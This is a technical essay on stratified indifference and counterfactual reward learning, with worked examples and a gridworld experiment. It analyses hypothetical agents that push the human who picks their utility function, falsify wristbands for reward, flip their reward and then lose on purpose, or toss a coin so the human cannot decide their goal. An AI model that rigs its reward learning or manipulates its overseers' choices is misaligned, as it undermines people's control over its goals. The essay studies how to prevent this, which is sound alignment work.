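An agent can influence a choice even when its action does not. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) describes a system in which the first agent makes decision A, which affects the second agent's utility, and the second agent makes decision B, which affects the first agent's utility. No path of arrows leads from A to the first agent's utility, so the first agent's action can't affect it.

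But the second agent will choose its decision rule in response to the first agent's. Kenton and colleagues represent these rules as separate variables in the graph, called mechanisms. A path then runs from the first agent's rule to the second agent's rule, to B, and to the first agent's utility. Their assumptions exclude agents that exploit this path, and their method for detecting agents misclassifies A as an ordinary chance variable. They leave open which agents would learn to influence their utility in this way.

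A human who chooses the AI's utility function could be in the position of the second agent. Everitt and colleagues note that a predictor of an AI may have access to its source code. Suppose the human reads the AI's program before writing u or v on the paper, and predicts whether the AI will make a costly display of favouring v. The human writes v if they expect the display and u if they don't, and their prediction is right 90% of the time. The AI acts before it has seen the paper. The display lowers the final value of both functions by 1, so the chosen function ends up with these values:

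| Action | Human chose u | Human chose v |
|---|---|---|
| No display | 2 | 10 |
| Display | 1 | 9 |

This is Newcomb's problem with a human as the predictor. For an evidential agent, the display is worth 0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × 1 = 8.2 and no display is worth 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 10 = 2.8, so the agent makes the display. A causal agent treats the human's choice as settled. If the probability of v is q, no display is worth 2 + 8q and the display is worth 1 + 8q, so the agent doesn't make the display.

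Stratification has no effect on either agent. The human has already chosen, so H is not a descendant of A, and setting A to ∅ doesn't change it. Therefore H_∅ = H and W′ = W. The causal agent behaves well here because it is a causal agent, and would do the same without stratification.

Stern describes how a causal theorist might defend this reasoning. On this defense, only an intervention counts as a genuine choice, and a predictor can't foresee an intervention. Even if the agent thinks it is probably not making a genuine choice, it should decide as if it were. An evidential theorist would reply that the human is usually right about what the agent will do.

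The incentive can return even for a causal agent if something selects its decision rule. Kenton and colleagues usually count the training process as part of the agent, because a finished policy doesn't adapt when the consequences of its actions change, while retraining would produce a different policy. If developers try many rules, let the human read each one, and keep the one that gets the highest W, they will select the rule that makes the display, which scores 8.2 on average, against 2.8 for the rule that doesn't.

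The remedy is to let A stand for the decision rule and make "no display" the default rule. The human's choice is then a descendant of A. Suppose the human's prediction errors come from a background variable, so that the human would misread either rule in the same 10% of cases. Under the default rule, the human writes u 90% of the time and v 10% of the time, so the default has a stratified value of 2.8.

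Under the rule that makes the display, the human's choice is always reversed, so the AI always pursues the function that the human would not have chosen by default. The function the human would have chosen stays at 0, and the display subtracts 1, so the stratified value is −1. A training process that maximised this value would keep the default rule.

A commenter on *Simplified explanation of stratification* suggested using strategies instead of actions, and Armstrong agreed. He also suggested that ∅ could be a causal process that prevents the AI from being switched on, instead of an action by the AI. If the human reads the program, this process has to act before they read it. Otherwise, the human's choice under ∅ will still depend on the AI's decision rule.

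*Cheating Death in Damascus* argues that the causal theory's dependency hypotheses leave out too much, and proposes functional decision theory instead. A functional decision theory agent considers what would follow if its decision procedure gave a certain output, including effects through people who have predicted that output. Such an agent would make the display if it maximised W. It would need a default for the output of its decision procedure, because a default for its action alone would leave the human's prediction unchanged.

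## Does the causal graph alone settle the answer?

The graph does not settle what a stratified agent should do, and neither does a causal Bayes net, which adds probabilities to the graph. The agent has to know what the human would have chosen under ∅ and what would happen to that same human under a different action, but a net gives the probabilities for each action separately. Two people can therefore agree on every arrow and probability in the net and still calculate different values of E_s.

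Some questions about incentives depend only on the arrows in the graph. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega et al., 2019) considers a system that uses a step counter to recommend how many calories a person should eat. The graph shows that the system might do better if it could observe the person's real physical activity, and that an estimate of walking distance based only on the step count would add nothing. Calculating how much better the system would do also requires the probability of each variable given its parents, and stratified indifference requires more than those probabilities.

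### A copy that works three times in four

Armstrong ran into the problem with a graph of two variables, A and B, each of which is 0 or 1. An arrow leads from A to B, and B equals A with probability 0.75, whichever value A has. Suppose A and B are both 0. What would B have been if A had been 1?

In any single case, B must respond to A in one of four ways:

- f₀: B is 0 whatever A is.
- f₁: B is 1 whatever A is.
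- f₂: B copies A.
- f₃: B reverses A.

Let p₀, p₁, p₂ and p₃ be the probabilities of these four functions. B is 0 after A = 0 under f₀ and f₂, and B is 1 after A = 1 under f₁ and f₂. Therefore

p₀ + p₂ = 0.75 and p₁ + p₂ = 0.75.

Since the four probabilities add up to 1, p₀ and p₁ both equal 0.75 − p₂, and p₃ equals p₂ − 0.5. None of them can be negative, so p₂ lies between 0.5 and 0.75.

Seeing B = 0 after A = 0 rules out f₁ and f₃, leaving f₀ and f₂. Only f₂ would have made B equal to 1 if A had been 1. The probability that B would have been 1 is therefore p₂/(p₀ + p₂) = p₂/0.75, which can be anything from 2/3 to 1.

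| How B works | Copies A | Reverses A | Always 0 | Always 1 | Probability that B would have been 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy or reverse | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Separate draw for each value of A | 0.5625 | 0.0625 | 0.1875 | 0.1875 | 0.75 |
| Copy or ignore | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 2/3 |

An engineer could build any of these devices. In the copy-or-reverse device, a hidden switch crosses the wires one time in four. The copy-or-ignore device copies A half the time and otherwise sets B by flipping a fair coin. Someone who repeatedly sets A and records B will find the same 75% agreement in every device, because each trial shows the response to only one value of A.

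Knowing more about the mechanism can narrow the range. If B never reverses A, for example, then p₃ is 0, p₂ must be 0.5, and the answer is exactly 2/3.

The stratified construction would not give this answer in the two-variable graph, which contains only A and its descendant B. The agent would condition on B = 0, then discard B and have no other evidence left. It would therefore always answer 0.75, as if B were drawn separately for each value of A.

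### The lottery with a fresh draw

The same thing can happen in the lottery. Suppose the net specifies only that the human makes each choice with probability one half under ∅. The randomness is then inside H, and L is the only non-descendant of A. When the agent assumes H = u under ∅, it learns nothing about L. It then discards H, sets the action and recomputes H from its parents, with no record of the choice it assumed.

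The payoffs are the same as before. After a win, the successor raises its own function to 1, and otherwise u is 0 and v is 0.5. The stratified value of doing nothing now takes three steps:

1. If the agent assumes that the human would choose u, it counts u. The ticket wins with probability 0.1, and the fresh draw leads the successor to pursue u half the time, so the expected value of u is 0.1 × 0.5 × 1 = 0.05.
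2. If the agent assumes that the human would choose v, it counts v. After a win, v is 1 half the time and 0.5 half the time. After a loss it is 0.5. The expected value of v is 0.1 × 0.75 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.525.
3. Each assumption has a weight of one half, so ∅ is worth 0.5 × 0.05 + 0.5 × 0.525 = 0.2875.

The other three actions leave no room for a fresh draw, because they determine the human's choice completely.

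| Action | Expected u, assuming the default choice is u | Expected v, assuming the default choice is v | E_s |
|---|---|---|---|
| ∅ | 0.05 | 0.525 | 0.2875 |
| Force u | 0.1 × 1 = 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.30 |
| Force v | 0 | 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.55 | 0.275 |
| u if and only if the ticket wins | 0.1 × 1 = 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.30 |

Only the value of ∅ differs from the earlier calculation, which gave 0.325, and this change reverses the result. The agent now gains 0.0125 by forcing u or by tying the choice to the draw.

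This follows from the formula for W′. The draw carries no information about the human, so the weights P(h | ∅, n) are one half in every background state, and W′ is ½u + ½v. A win adds 1 to u if the successor pursues u, but only 0.5 to v if it pursues v, so an agent with this goal wants a successor that pursues u. The calculation doesn't depend on the human's wishes, so the agent would gain nothing by finding out what they are.

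Armstrong's figure of 0.325 for ∅ relies on an equality that he states without comment in *Corrigibility through stratified indifference and learning*:

E_∅,u(u | ∅) = E(u | ∅, I_u = 1).

With a fresh draw, the left side is 0.05 and the right side is 0.1. The equality holds only if a human who would choose u under ∅ does choose u when the agent takes action ∅. Statisticians call this consistency. *Multivariate Counterfactual Systems And Causal Graphical Models* (Shpitser, Richardson and Robins, 2020) describes it as an assumption needed to link counterfactuals to data: if someone received a treatment, the outcome they would have had with that treatment is the outcome they did have.

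A stable preference in the background helps, but only if the choice follows it closely enough. Let m be the probability that the fresh draw produces the choice that the agent assumed. Without the prize, the function that the agent counts is worth 0.25 on average. The prize adds 0.75 on average, provided that the ticket wins and the successor pursues that function. Doing nothing is therefore worth

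0.25 + 0.1 × m × 0.75 = 0.25 + 0.075m,

which is higher than 0.30 only if m is above 2/3.

Suppose the human is equally likely to prefer u or v, and this preference is a background variable. If the choice matches the preference 75% of the time, with the errors arising inside H, then m is 0.75² + 0.25² = 0.625 and doing nothing is worth about 0.297, so the agent still forces u. If the choice matches 90% of the time, m is 0.82 and doing nothing is worth 0.3115, which is better than forcing u. But if the agent could discover the preference and enforce it, doing so would be worth 0.25 + 0.075 × 0.9 = 0.3175, so it would override the human in the 10% of cases where the choice departs from the preference.

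### Moving the randomness into the background

We can fix this by using a structural causal model, as Armstrong does in *Simplified explanation of stratification*, and keeping all the randomness in exogenous variables. In the lottery, we add an exogenous variable C, which is independent of the draw and equals u or v with probability one half each. H equals C after the action ∅, and the other three actions determine H as before.

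C is not a descendant of A, so the agent keeps what it learns about C. If it assumes H = u under ∅, C must be u, so the human chooses u again if the agent then takes the action ∅. Then m = 1 and the value returns to 0.325, so doing nothing is again the best of the four actions.

The background fact C could be the human's temperament instead of a coin in their head. In the discussion of Armstrong's proposal, Jessica Taylor gave an example in which patient humans leave an idle AI running and impatient ones shut it down.

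In this model, the weights in W′ are all 0 or 1, so E_s(a) is again the expected value, after a, of the function the human would have chosen under ∅.

Galles and Pearl, in *An axiomatic characterization of causal counterfactuals* (1998), identified the rules that counterfactuals obey in structural models. Under the rule of effectiveness, a variable has whatever value someone sets it to. Under composition, if setting X to some value would make W equal to w, then also setting W to w changes nothing else. For models without feedback, these two rules are complete, meaning that every other general rule follows from them. Both also hold in David Lewis's account of counterfactuals, which appeals to the possible worlds most similar to our own, so the structural reading adds no restrictions to his. Consistency is a special case of composition, so a structural model excludes the fresh draw under ∅.

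An exogenous variable can contain a complete list of responses. Shpitser and colleagues define the random term for a variable as the set of values the variable would take for each setting of its parents. For Armstrong's B, the possible lists are the four functions f₀ to f₃. These functions correspond to Frangakis and Rubin's groups of patients, with A as the treatment and B as the measurement.

In the lottery, H's parents have eight possible settings, from four actions and two possible draws. The three interfering actions determine six entries on the list, so only the choices under ∅ after a win and after a loss remain open. Some humans might choose u in both cases, and others only after a win. No experiment can show both entries for the same human in the same round, but this doesn't matter. The agent can't change the draw, so only the entry for the actual draw affects E_s.

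The calculation can also be drawn as Pearl's "twin network", two copies of the model that share the same exogenous variables. In the lottery, the shared variables are C and L. One copy contains the action ∅ and the choice H_∅, and the other contains the action a, the choice the human really makes and the final values of u and v. The agent assumes a choice in the ∅ copy and infers C from it, which is the abduction step. It then sets the action in the other copy and predicts the result. Shpitser and colleagues point out that the usual graphical test for independence doesn't find every independence in a twin network, because the drawing leaves out some deterministic relationships between the variables.

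### Choices that a small disturbance would change

In a structural model, the human is guaranteed to make the same choice if the agent repeats ∅, but may choose differently if the agent takes another action that leaves the human free to choose.

Suppose the agent can do some useful work before the human decides, which adds 0.05 to both functions. The human still chooses u or v with probability one half each, whatever the draw. Let m now be the probability that this choice is the same as the choice under ∅, and suppose it doesn't depend on the draw. The work is worth

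0.05 + 0.25 + 0.075m = 0.30 + 0.075m,

which can be anything from 0.30 to 0.375. The probabilities in the net are the same for every value of m. If the work never changes anyone's choice, the agent prefers it to doing nothing, which is worth 0.325. If the work reverses every choice, the agent would rather do nothing.

Now suppose the human decides by tossing a coin, and the slight movement of air from the agent's machinery affects how it lands. The result after the work is then unrelated to the result under ∅, so m is one half and the work is worth 0.3375. Doing the work and also forcing u is worth 0.35, so the agent interferes, even though its model is structural and its beliefs are correct.

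The human's free choice now agrees with the default choice only half the time, so it has no special value to the agent. Leaving the human free is better than forcing u only if m exceeds 2/3, the same threshold as before. The threshold depends on the payoffs, but the problem affects any agent whose ordinary activity disturbs the details of a finely balanced decision. If there is no fact about how the coin would have landed under ∅, as in Gallow's example of a bet on a coin, then H_∅ has no definite value.

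### Dawid's objection

The statistician Philip Dawid objects to models that assign each person a fixed response to every possible treatment. A person receives one treatment at a time, so nobody observes two of the responses together. Different assumptions about how the responses are related can therefore fit the same data equally well. Dawid argues that researchers should not rely on conclusions that depend on such assumptions, and that they can choose treatments using only the probability of each outcome given each treatment. In Armstrong's example, this would mean using the 75% figure and declining to choose between the copy-or-reverse device and the copy-or-ignore device.

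People who work with counterfactuals accept part of this. Shpitser and colleagues discuss a common kind of structural model in which the random terms for different variables are independent. This model lets researchers draw more conclusions, but it includes assumptions that no experiment on the variables in the graph could confirm, even in principle. It imposes 94 more constraints than a more cautious model for three two-valued variables with all possible arrows between them, and 32,423 more for four such variables.

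However, the objection does not apply to every counterfactual. *What Counterfactuals Can Be Tested*, by Shpitser and Pearl, gives a complete account of which counterfactual probabilities can be worked out from experiments. An example in *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (Park and Lee, 2026) shows how data can sometimes settle what would have happened. In a clinic, physicians give treatment 0 to the oldest 20% of patients and treatment 1 to everyone else. None of the patients on treatment 0 recover. With one choice of numbers, 37.5% of those on treatment 1 do, so treatment 1 looks better.

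Researchers then assign treatments regardless of age. 40% of patients recover on treatment 0 and only 30% on treatment 1, which reverses the ranking. The oldest 20% never recover on treatment 0, so the 40% who recover must all come from the other 80%, who normally get treatment 1. Half of the patients who normally get treatment 1 would therefore recover on treatment 0. The two sets of data together determine this proportion, even though no single patient's outcome is observed under both treatments.

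In *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2021) call these three levels of causal question seeing, doing and imagining. The recovery rates in the clinic's records belong to seeing, those in the trial to doing, and the question about the other treatment to imagining. A causal Bayes net answers questions about seeing and doing. E_s belongs to imagining because it combines the choice under ∅ with the consequences of a.

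In Armstrong's example, no combination of data on A and B settles the question, but someone could open the device and look for a switch. The result can't be tested using only the variables in the graph, and adding a variable may make it testable. For a human, this could mean asking about their preferences, or finding out whether they are patient, before the agent acts. The agent could also calculate the range of values that fit the data, and prefer an action only if it is better throughout that range.

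The causal graph and the data do not settle the answer when the cause of the choice cannot be observed, as may be the case for a finely balanced decision in someone's brain. Two developers could then build agents with the same graph and the same data, the first assuming that useful work never changes the human's choice and the second assuming that it always does. Only the first agent would do the work. Observing more of people's choices would never show which developer was right. The assumption would in effect be part of the agent's goal, which makes it harder to correct than a mistaken belief.

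### Recording a choice before overriding it

An experiment can measure some of these quantities directly by recording what a person was about to do and then imposing something else. All the independence assumptions in Shpitser and colleagues' more cautious model can be tested in principle if researchers can observe the value a variable would naturally take and then intervene on it an instant later.

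*Sequential Counterfactual Decision-Making Under Confounded Reward* (Skalnes, 2022) describes such an experiment with a driver called Doc and a computer called Rob that is built into the steering wheel. Doc turns the wheel left or right, and road conditions affect both his choice and the chance of a crash. Rob senses Doc's choice and decides which way the car goes. To estimate how often turning right would have avoided a crash when Doc chose left, researchers take the trials in which Doc chose left and Rob turned right, and count how many ended safely. This requires that Rob sense Doc's choice accurately and that road conditions stay the same between Doc's choice and Rob's intervention.

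Doc's choice is worth recording because it can reveal something about the road. For example, suppose an obstacle is equally likely to be on the left or the right, and in fog Doc steers towards it 80% of the time. An ordinary experiment that assigns directions at random finds that each is safe half the time. But if Rob reverses every choice Doc makes, the car is safe 80% of the time. Skalnes shows that the best policy based on the intended choice is never worse than the best policy that ignores it, and can be better only if the intended choice carries information about the reward.

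Researchers could use the same design to measure the stratified value of forcing v in the lottery. In each of 1,000 rounds, the agent does nothing, the human chooses, and the researchers record the choice, then replace it with v before the successor reads it. On average, the human picks u in 500 rounds, and u ends at 0 in all of them. The human picks v in the other 500. The ticket wins in 50 of these, where v ends at 1, and loses in 450, where v ends at 0.5. The total is 50 + 225 = 275, or 0.275 per round. This equals the calculated E_s, and the researchers don't need to know the function that produces the human's choice.

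The design works for interference that comes after the choice, such as overwriting a piece of paper, but not for persuasion, because once the human has chosen freely, nobody can present the agent's arguments to the same person in the same state of mind. Researchers can measure how often people choose u with and without the arguments, but these frequencies don't determine m, as in the example of useful work.

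*An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning*, a December 2024 technical report by Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee, describes "counterfactual policies" that take an agent's initial intention into account, and a randomisation method for learning them. It also discusses the trade-off between getting the best result and preserving the agent's autonomy, which arises whenever something like Rob can overrule a driver.

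Park and Lee extend this to systems in which different mechanisms can receive different versions of the same input. They specify what an experimenter must be able to do to carry out each counterfactual action, because a counterfactual can be defined exactly in mathematics and still be impossible to carry out in practice. Their algorithms then remove redundant and inferior actions while keeping at least one optimal action.

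In Armstrong's setting, such a capability would mean showing the human what they would have seen if the agent had done nothing, while the agent takes action a elsewhere. The human's choice would then be H_∅, and researchers could record it alongside the effects of a on the rest of the world. They still wouldn't learn what the same human would have chosen after seeing a. But developers who could shield a human this well could give the successor the recorded choice, and the agent wouldn't need to infer it.

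A sequence of actions is harder to handle. Skalnes considers a driver who first sets the turn signal and then turns the wheel. If Rob changes the signal, the driver's next decision is a response to the changed signal, so it doesn't show how the driver would have turned the wheel if Rob had left the signal alone. Skalnes gives estimates for the results of overriding both decisions in turn, but leaves open whether those estimates can recover the counterfactual in which neither original decision was disturbed. An agent that acts repeatedly around a human has the same difficulty, because once its first action affects the human, their later choices no longer show what they would have chosen if the agent had never acted.

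## How does the method work for an agent that acts and learns over many steps?

For an agent that acts many times, a default policy π₀ replaces the default action ∅. The initial state of the world replaces the non-descendants, because it can't depend on the agent's actions, while anything after the first action may. The agent works out what would have happened if it had followed π₀ from the start.

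Armstrong and O'Rourke call this method the "policy counterfactual". They use a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a standard model of an agent that sees only part of its surroundings. The world starts in a hidden state s₀, drawn from a known probability distribution. At each step the agent makes an observation and takes an action, and the world moves to a new state, which may depend partly on chance. The agent's history h lists its observations and actions so far.

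Let X be the event that the designers want to use to select the reward, such as the human choosing u. The agent can influence X, so its reward depends on a substitute event Y instead: "X would have happened under π₀". The agent calculates the probability of Y in two steps:

1. For each possible initial state s, find I_X(π₀, s), the probability that X happens if the world starts in s and the agent follows π₀ throughout.
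2. Average these probabilities, weighting each initial state by how likely it is given the agent's actual history.

In symbols,

I_Y(h) = Σₛ P(s₀ = s | h)·I_X(π₀, s).

(The paper also writes this formula out in full, with π where it must mean π₀. With π, the agent's own policy, Y would again depend on what the agent does.) If R₀ is the reward for cases where Y happens and R₁ the reward for cases where it doesn't, the agent maximises

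R(Y) = I_Y·R₀ + (1 − I_Y)·R₁.

Armstrong and O'Rourke prove that Y is unriggable. I_X(π₀, s) assumes π₀, so the agent's actual behaviour has no effect on it. That behaviour does affect what the agent learns about the initial state, but an agent can't expect new evidence to move its beliefs in a particular direction. Suppose it thinks there is a 2/3 probability that a customer is an adult, and then checks. The probability has a 2/3 chance of becoming 1 and a 1/3 chance of becoming 0, so on average it is still 2/3.

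This is the stratified calculation with s₀ in place of the non-descendants. The utility function W′ gives u the weight P(H = u | ∅, n), and I_X(π₀, s₀) is the same weight for a policy instead of a single action. The agent can't see s₀, so it uses I_Y, which averages I_X over the initial states that fit its history. Averaging doesn't change any expected values, because R₀ and R₁ depend only on the history. In 2017, Armstrong described this kind of learner as equivalent to his earlier stratified agents.

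Unlike the stratified agent, an agent with the reward R(Y) keeps that reward after the human has chosen, so it has no conflict with its later self. The stratified agent's successor maximised whichever function the human actually chose, which gave the stratified agent a reason to control its successor.

In the lottery, this changes the values of the interfering actions. Suppose the initial state contains the result of the draw and C, the function the human would choose if left alone. If the agent does nothing, the human's choice reveals C, the agent pursues that function, and the value is 0.325 as before. If the agent forces a choice or ties it to the draw, it learns nothing about C. After a win, spending the money on u gives an average of 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75, and spending it on v gives an average of 0.5. The agent therefore chooses u. After a loss, the average is 0.25. Each of the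 three interfering actions therefore has a value of 0.1 × 0.75 + 0.9 × 0.25 = 0.30.

The agent now leaves the human alone to learn from the choice. If it could find out C in some other way without any loss, such as by asking beforehand, all four actions would be worth 0.325.

### The wristband robot

Armstrong and O'Rourke's robot at the concert venue gives everyone a wristband so that it can sell more drinks later. Half the customers are adults. The robot earns about 0.497 per customer if it gives wristbands only to people who look old enough, and 0.99 if it gives them to everyone.

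To apply the policy counterfactual, Armstrong and O'Rourke let X be the event that the customer has a wristband, and let π₀ be "always ask for identification". The robot only has to reason about π₀, which would be a poor policy to follow. Its average reward is −1 per customer, because each check reduces the reward by 1 and asking at the bar leads to a drink half the time at random, which gains nothing on average. If the robot always asked for identification, every adult would get a wristband and no minor would, so Y is the event that the customer is an adult. I_Y is the probability of this given what the robot has seen.

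The penalties at the door stay the same. For each drink it serves, the robot now gets a reward equal to the probability that the customer is an adult minus the probability that the customer is a minor. The table gives the expected reward of each action at the door, assuming the robot then takes the best action at the bar.

| Action at the door | Customer looks adult | Customer looks underage |
|---|---|---|
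| Give a wristband | 0.333 | −0.007 |
| Refuse a wristband | 0.327 | 0 |
| Ask for identification | −0.333 | −0.667 |

The robot gives wristbands to people who look adult and refuses the others. At the bar, it serves anyone who is more likely than not to be an adult. Armstrong and O'Rourke prove that this is its best policy. The robot no longer gains anything by giving a minor a wristband, because the wristband doesn't make the minor an adult, and serving a minor reduces its reward by 1.

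The robot is no better at judging ages than before. A third of the people who look adult are minors, and the human catches only 1% of these minors, so 33% of the drinks go to minors. The robot that gave everyone a wristband did worse, serving almost half its drinks to minors. The policy counterfactual removed the robot's reason to falsify the wristbands, and the remaining mistakes come from its poor evidence about age and the high penalty for checking.

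### Riggable, unriggable and uninfluenceable learning

The wristband robot knows both its possible rewards and has to estimate only one fact. More generally, an agent may have to learn its reward function while acting on what it has learned so far. Armstrong and colleagues define a learning process as a rule that assigns a probability to each reward function after each complete history. Weighting the reward functions by these probabilities gives an average reward function, e(h).

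A learning process is unriggable if, from any point onwards, the expected value of e(h) is the same for every policy the agent could follow. Otherwise it is riggable.

Uninfluenceable learning processes satisfy a stricter condition. Let μ stand for a possible environment, which specifies how the world would respond to whatever the agent does. The learning process is uninfluenceable if some fixed rule P(R | μ) links environments to reward functions, and the agent's history matters only as evidence about the environment:

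P(R | h) = Σ_μ P(R | μ)·P(μ | h).

An uninfluenceable process is always unriggable, for the same reason Y was. The agent can choose which evidence to collect, but it can't expect the evidence to favour a particular environment.

The child who will adopt whichever career a parent recommends can have any of these kinds of learning process, depending on what the parents would say:

- If the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor", the process is riggable, because the child picks a career by picking a parent.
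- If the parents are sure to agree, but the child doesn't know on what, the process is uninfluenceable. Both parents would reveal the same fact.
- If all four combinations of answers are equally likely, the process is unriggable but not uninfluenceable. Asking either parent leads to each career with probability one half.

Armstrong and colleagues show why the last process fails the stricter condition. Suppose some rule did link the parents' answers to the right career, and consider the environment in which the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor". A child who asks the mother and hears "banker" becomes certain that banking is right. This environment is still possible after that answer, so the rule must assign banking to it. A child who asks the father and hears "doctor" becomes certain that medicine is right, so by the same reasoning the rule must assign medicine to this environment.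 The rule can't assign both careers to the same environment, so no such rule exists.

### Influence without bias

An agent can exploit a learning process that is unriggable but not uninfluenceable. *Uninfluenceable learning agents*, a forum post on these definitions, gives the example of an agent that can either wait for a human to confirm which of two reward functions is right or pick one at random. The human is equally likely to confirm either one. If the learning process accepts a random pick as an answer, it is unriggable, because each reward function has probability one half whatever the agent does. But by picking at random, the agent prevents the human from deciding which reward function it learns.

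To see why an agent would do this, suppose a robot has to find out whether to cook or tidy. It scores 10 for doing the right task at once, 8 for doing it after waiting for the human's answer, and 0 for doing the wrong task. If a coin toss counts as an answer, the robot scores 10 by tossing a coin and 8 by waiting, so it tosses the coin. If only the human's answer counts, a coin toss gives the robot no information. It would do the right task half the time and score 5 on average, so it prefers to wait.

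Armstrong and colleagues describe a worse case, in which a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black in a game of chess. The agent normally gets a reward of 1 if its own side wins, but before the toss it can reverse the reward, so that it gets 1 if the other side wins. The probability that it will want white to win is one half with or without the reversal, so the process is unriggable. But losing on purpose is much easier than winning, so the agent reverses the reward and then loses. The translation method had the same problem, because fixing the average weight on u still let the agent decide which draws went with which choice.

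Specifying exactly what counts as an answer can block such moves. In a case discussed under *The best value indifference method so far*, people have already decided whether to order an AI to shut down or to make paperclips, and the AI learns its goal only by observing that command at a set time. It can't randomise the outcome in advance, because the command is a particular physical event and the decision behind it is in the past. But the process is safe only because the case assumes that the AI has no influence over the decision.

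### Losing reward for certain

Riggable learning can also make an agent choose a certain loss of reward, whichever reward function is correct. Suppose the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor", as before, but asking the mother lowers the reward by 1 under both reward functions. The child still asks her, because 10 − 1 = 9 is more than the 1 available from medicine. Asking the father would have given a higher score on both functions, with 10 instead of 9 for banking and 1 instead of 0 for medicine. The child accepts this loss to settle on the career that scores more.

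Armstrong and colleagues prove that the best policy for an unriggable process never sacrifices reward for certain. They also prove a near-converse. For any riggable process, one can replace the reward functions with others that preserve their weighted averages, so that the best policy does sacrifice reward for certain. Some riggable processes don't show the problem with their original reward functions, but all of them have the structure that allows it.

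According to a third theorem, if the set of possible environments is large enough, then for every unriggable process there is an uninfluenceable one with the same average reward function after every history. An agent's expected reward depends only on these averages, so the agent behaves identically under both processes.

This result is less reassuring than it may appear. For the child whose parents are equally likely to give any combination of answers, the matching uninfluenceable process links environments to reward functions as follows, where B is the reward function for banking and D the one for medicine:

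| Parents' answers | Right reward function |
|---|---|
| Both "banker" | 1.5B − 0.5D |
| Both "doctor" | 1.5D − 0.5B |
| One of each | 0.5B + 0.5D |

If the mother says "banker", the father is equally likely to say either, and the average of the first and last rows is B. But the goals are odd, because success as a doctor counts against the child in a world where both parents recommend banking. Uninfluenceability guarantees that the goal comes from facts outside the agent's control, but not that anyone would endorse how those facts determine it.

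For the chess player, the theorem also needs additional environments in which the coin would have landed heads if the agent had reversed its reward and tails if it had not. Most people would assume that the coin lands the same way in both cases, but under that assumption no rule can match the agent's learning process. The additional environments leave the probability of everything the agent might see unchanged, and alter only what it would have seen if it had acted differently.

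Negative weights also appear when Armstrong and colleagues apply the translation method at every step to make a riggable process unriggable. In their example, the default action guarantees the reward function R. After another action, the reward function is R or R′ with equal probability, depending on an observation. The corrected process instead produces either 1.5R − 0.5R′ or 0.5R + 0.5R′ after that second action. The average is R, as under the default, but half the time the agent has a reason to work against R′.

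### Asking a parent in a gridworld

The counterfactual construction needs no such corrections. For each environment, the agent calculates which histories the policy π₀ would lead to and what the original learning process would conclude from them. This gives each environment a probability for each reward function, so the new learning process is uninfluenceable whatever the original was like.

Armstrong and colleagues compared a standard learner and a counterfactual learner on a 4 × 3 grid. The father is one square west of the agent's start and the mother is two squares east. Money, worth 10 to a banker, is one square north, and a stethoscope, worth 1 to a doctor, is one square south. Each move reduces the reward by 0.1, and the episode ends when the agent reaches either object or walks into a wall. An agent that has asked neither parent assigns each reward function a probability of one half.

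The default policy was to walk east to the mother, so the counterfactual learner treated her answer as the right one, whether or not it asked her. Both agents learned by Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the long-run reward of each action in each situation by trial and error. The researchers repeated the training 1,000 times for each setup. The table gives the value of each agent's best policy. The "true reward" is based on the career the mother would recommend.

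| What the parents would say | Standard agent's own estimate | Standard agent's true reward | Counterfactual agent's true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| All four combinations equally likely | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| Always the same answer, equally likely to be either | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

In the first setup, both agents know in advance what each parent would say. The counterfactual agent goes straight to the money. The standard agent walks to the mother and back first, because its learning process gives banking a probability of 1 only if her answer is in its history. It incurs a penalty of 0.4 for the trip and learns nothing new.

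When both parents would say "doctor", the standard agent avoids asking. Until it asks, half of its reward comes from banking, so it estimates that taking the money is worth 0.5 × 10 − 0.1 = 4.9. But the right career is medicine, and the money is worth nothing to a doctor. The counterfactual agent takes the stethoscope without asking.

When all four combinations are equally likely, the standard agent asks the father because he is closer. It scores 5.2 on average when the parents agree and −0.3 when they disagree. The counterfactual agent makes the longer trip to ask the mother. If the parents always agree, asking either one is enough, so both agents ask the father.

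The counterfactual agent's advantage depends partly on how the researchers scored the results. They defined the right answer as the mother's, which is also what the default policy would have revealed. If they had counted the father's answer as right in the third setup, the standard agent would have scored 5.2 and the counterfactual agent 2.25. Whichever parent is right, the experiments show that the standard agent asks questions it can already answer and avoids questions whose answers would lower its reward. The experiments don't test whether an agent could work out what a real person would have said, because the researchers gave both agents the correct probabilities and the rules for updating their goals.

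### Environments that the agent cannot tell apart

The policy counterfactual relies on what the initial state reveals about the human, so it matters where a model puts its randomness. This is the problem of the fresh draw in a new form. Take the robot that can wait for the human's answer or toss a coin, and let π₀ be waiting. Each action leads to "cook" or "tidy" with probability one half. At least three models fit this description:

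- There is one initial state, and chance decides the result after the robot acts.
- There are four equally likely initial states, one for each combination of the human's answer and the coin's result.
- There are two equally likely initial states. In one, the human would say "cook" and the coin would also come up "cook". In the other, both would give "tidy".

The robot acts only once, so nothing it could observe would distinguish these models. But the counterfactual learner draws different conclusions in each, and so behaves differently. The values again use scores of 10 for starting the right task at once and 8 for starting it after waiting.

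| Model | Probability of cooking after the human says "cook" | Probability of cooking after the coin says "cook" | Value of waiting | Value of tossing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One initial state | 0.5 | 0.5 | 4 | 5 |
| Four initial states | 1 | 0.5 | 8 | 5 |
| Two initial states | 1 | 1 | 8 | 10 |

With one initial state, the robot has nothing to infer, so it still gives cooking a probability of one half after hearing the human say "cook". It never learns its goal and has no reason to wait. With two initial states, the coin reliably indicates what the human would have said, so tossing it is a legitimate way to learn. The robot waits for the human, as the designers would probably expect, only when there are four initial states.

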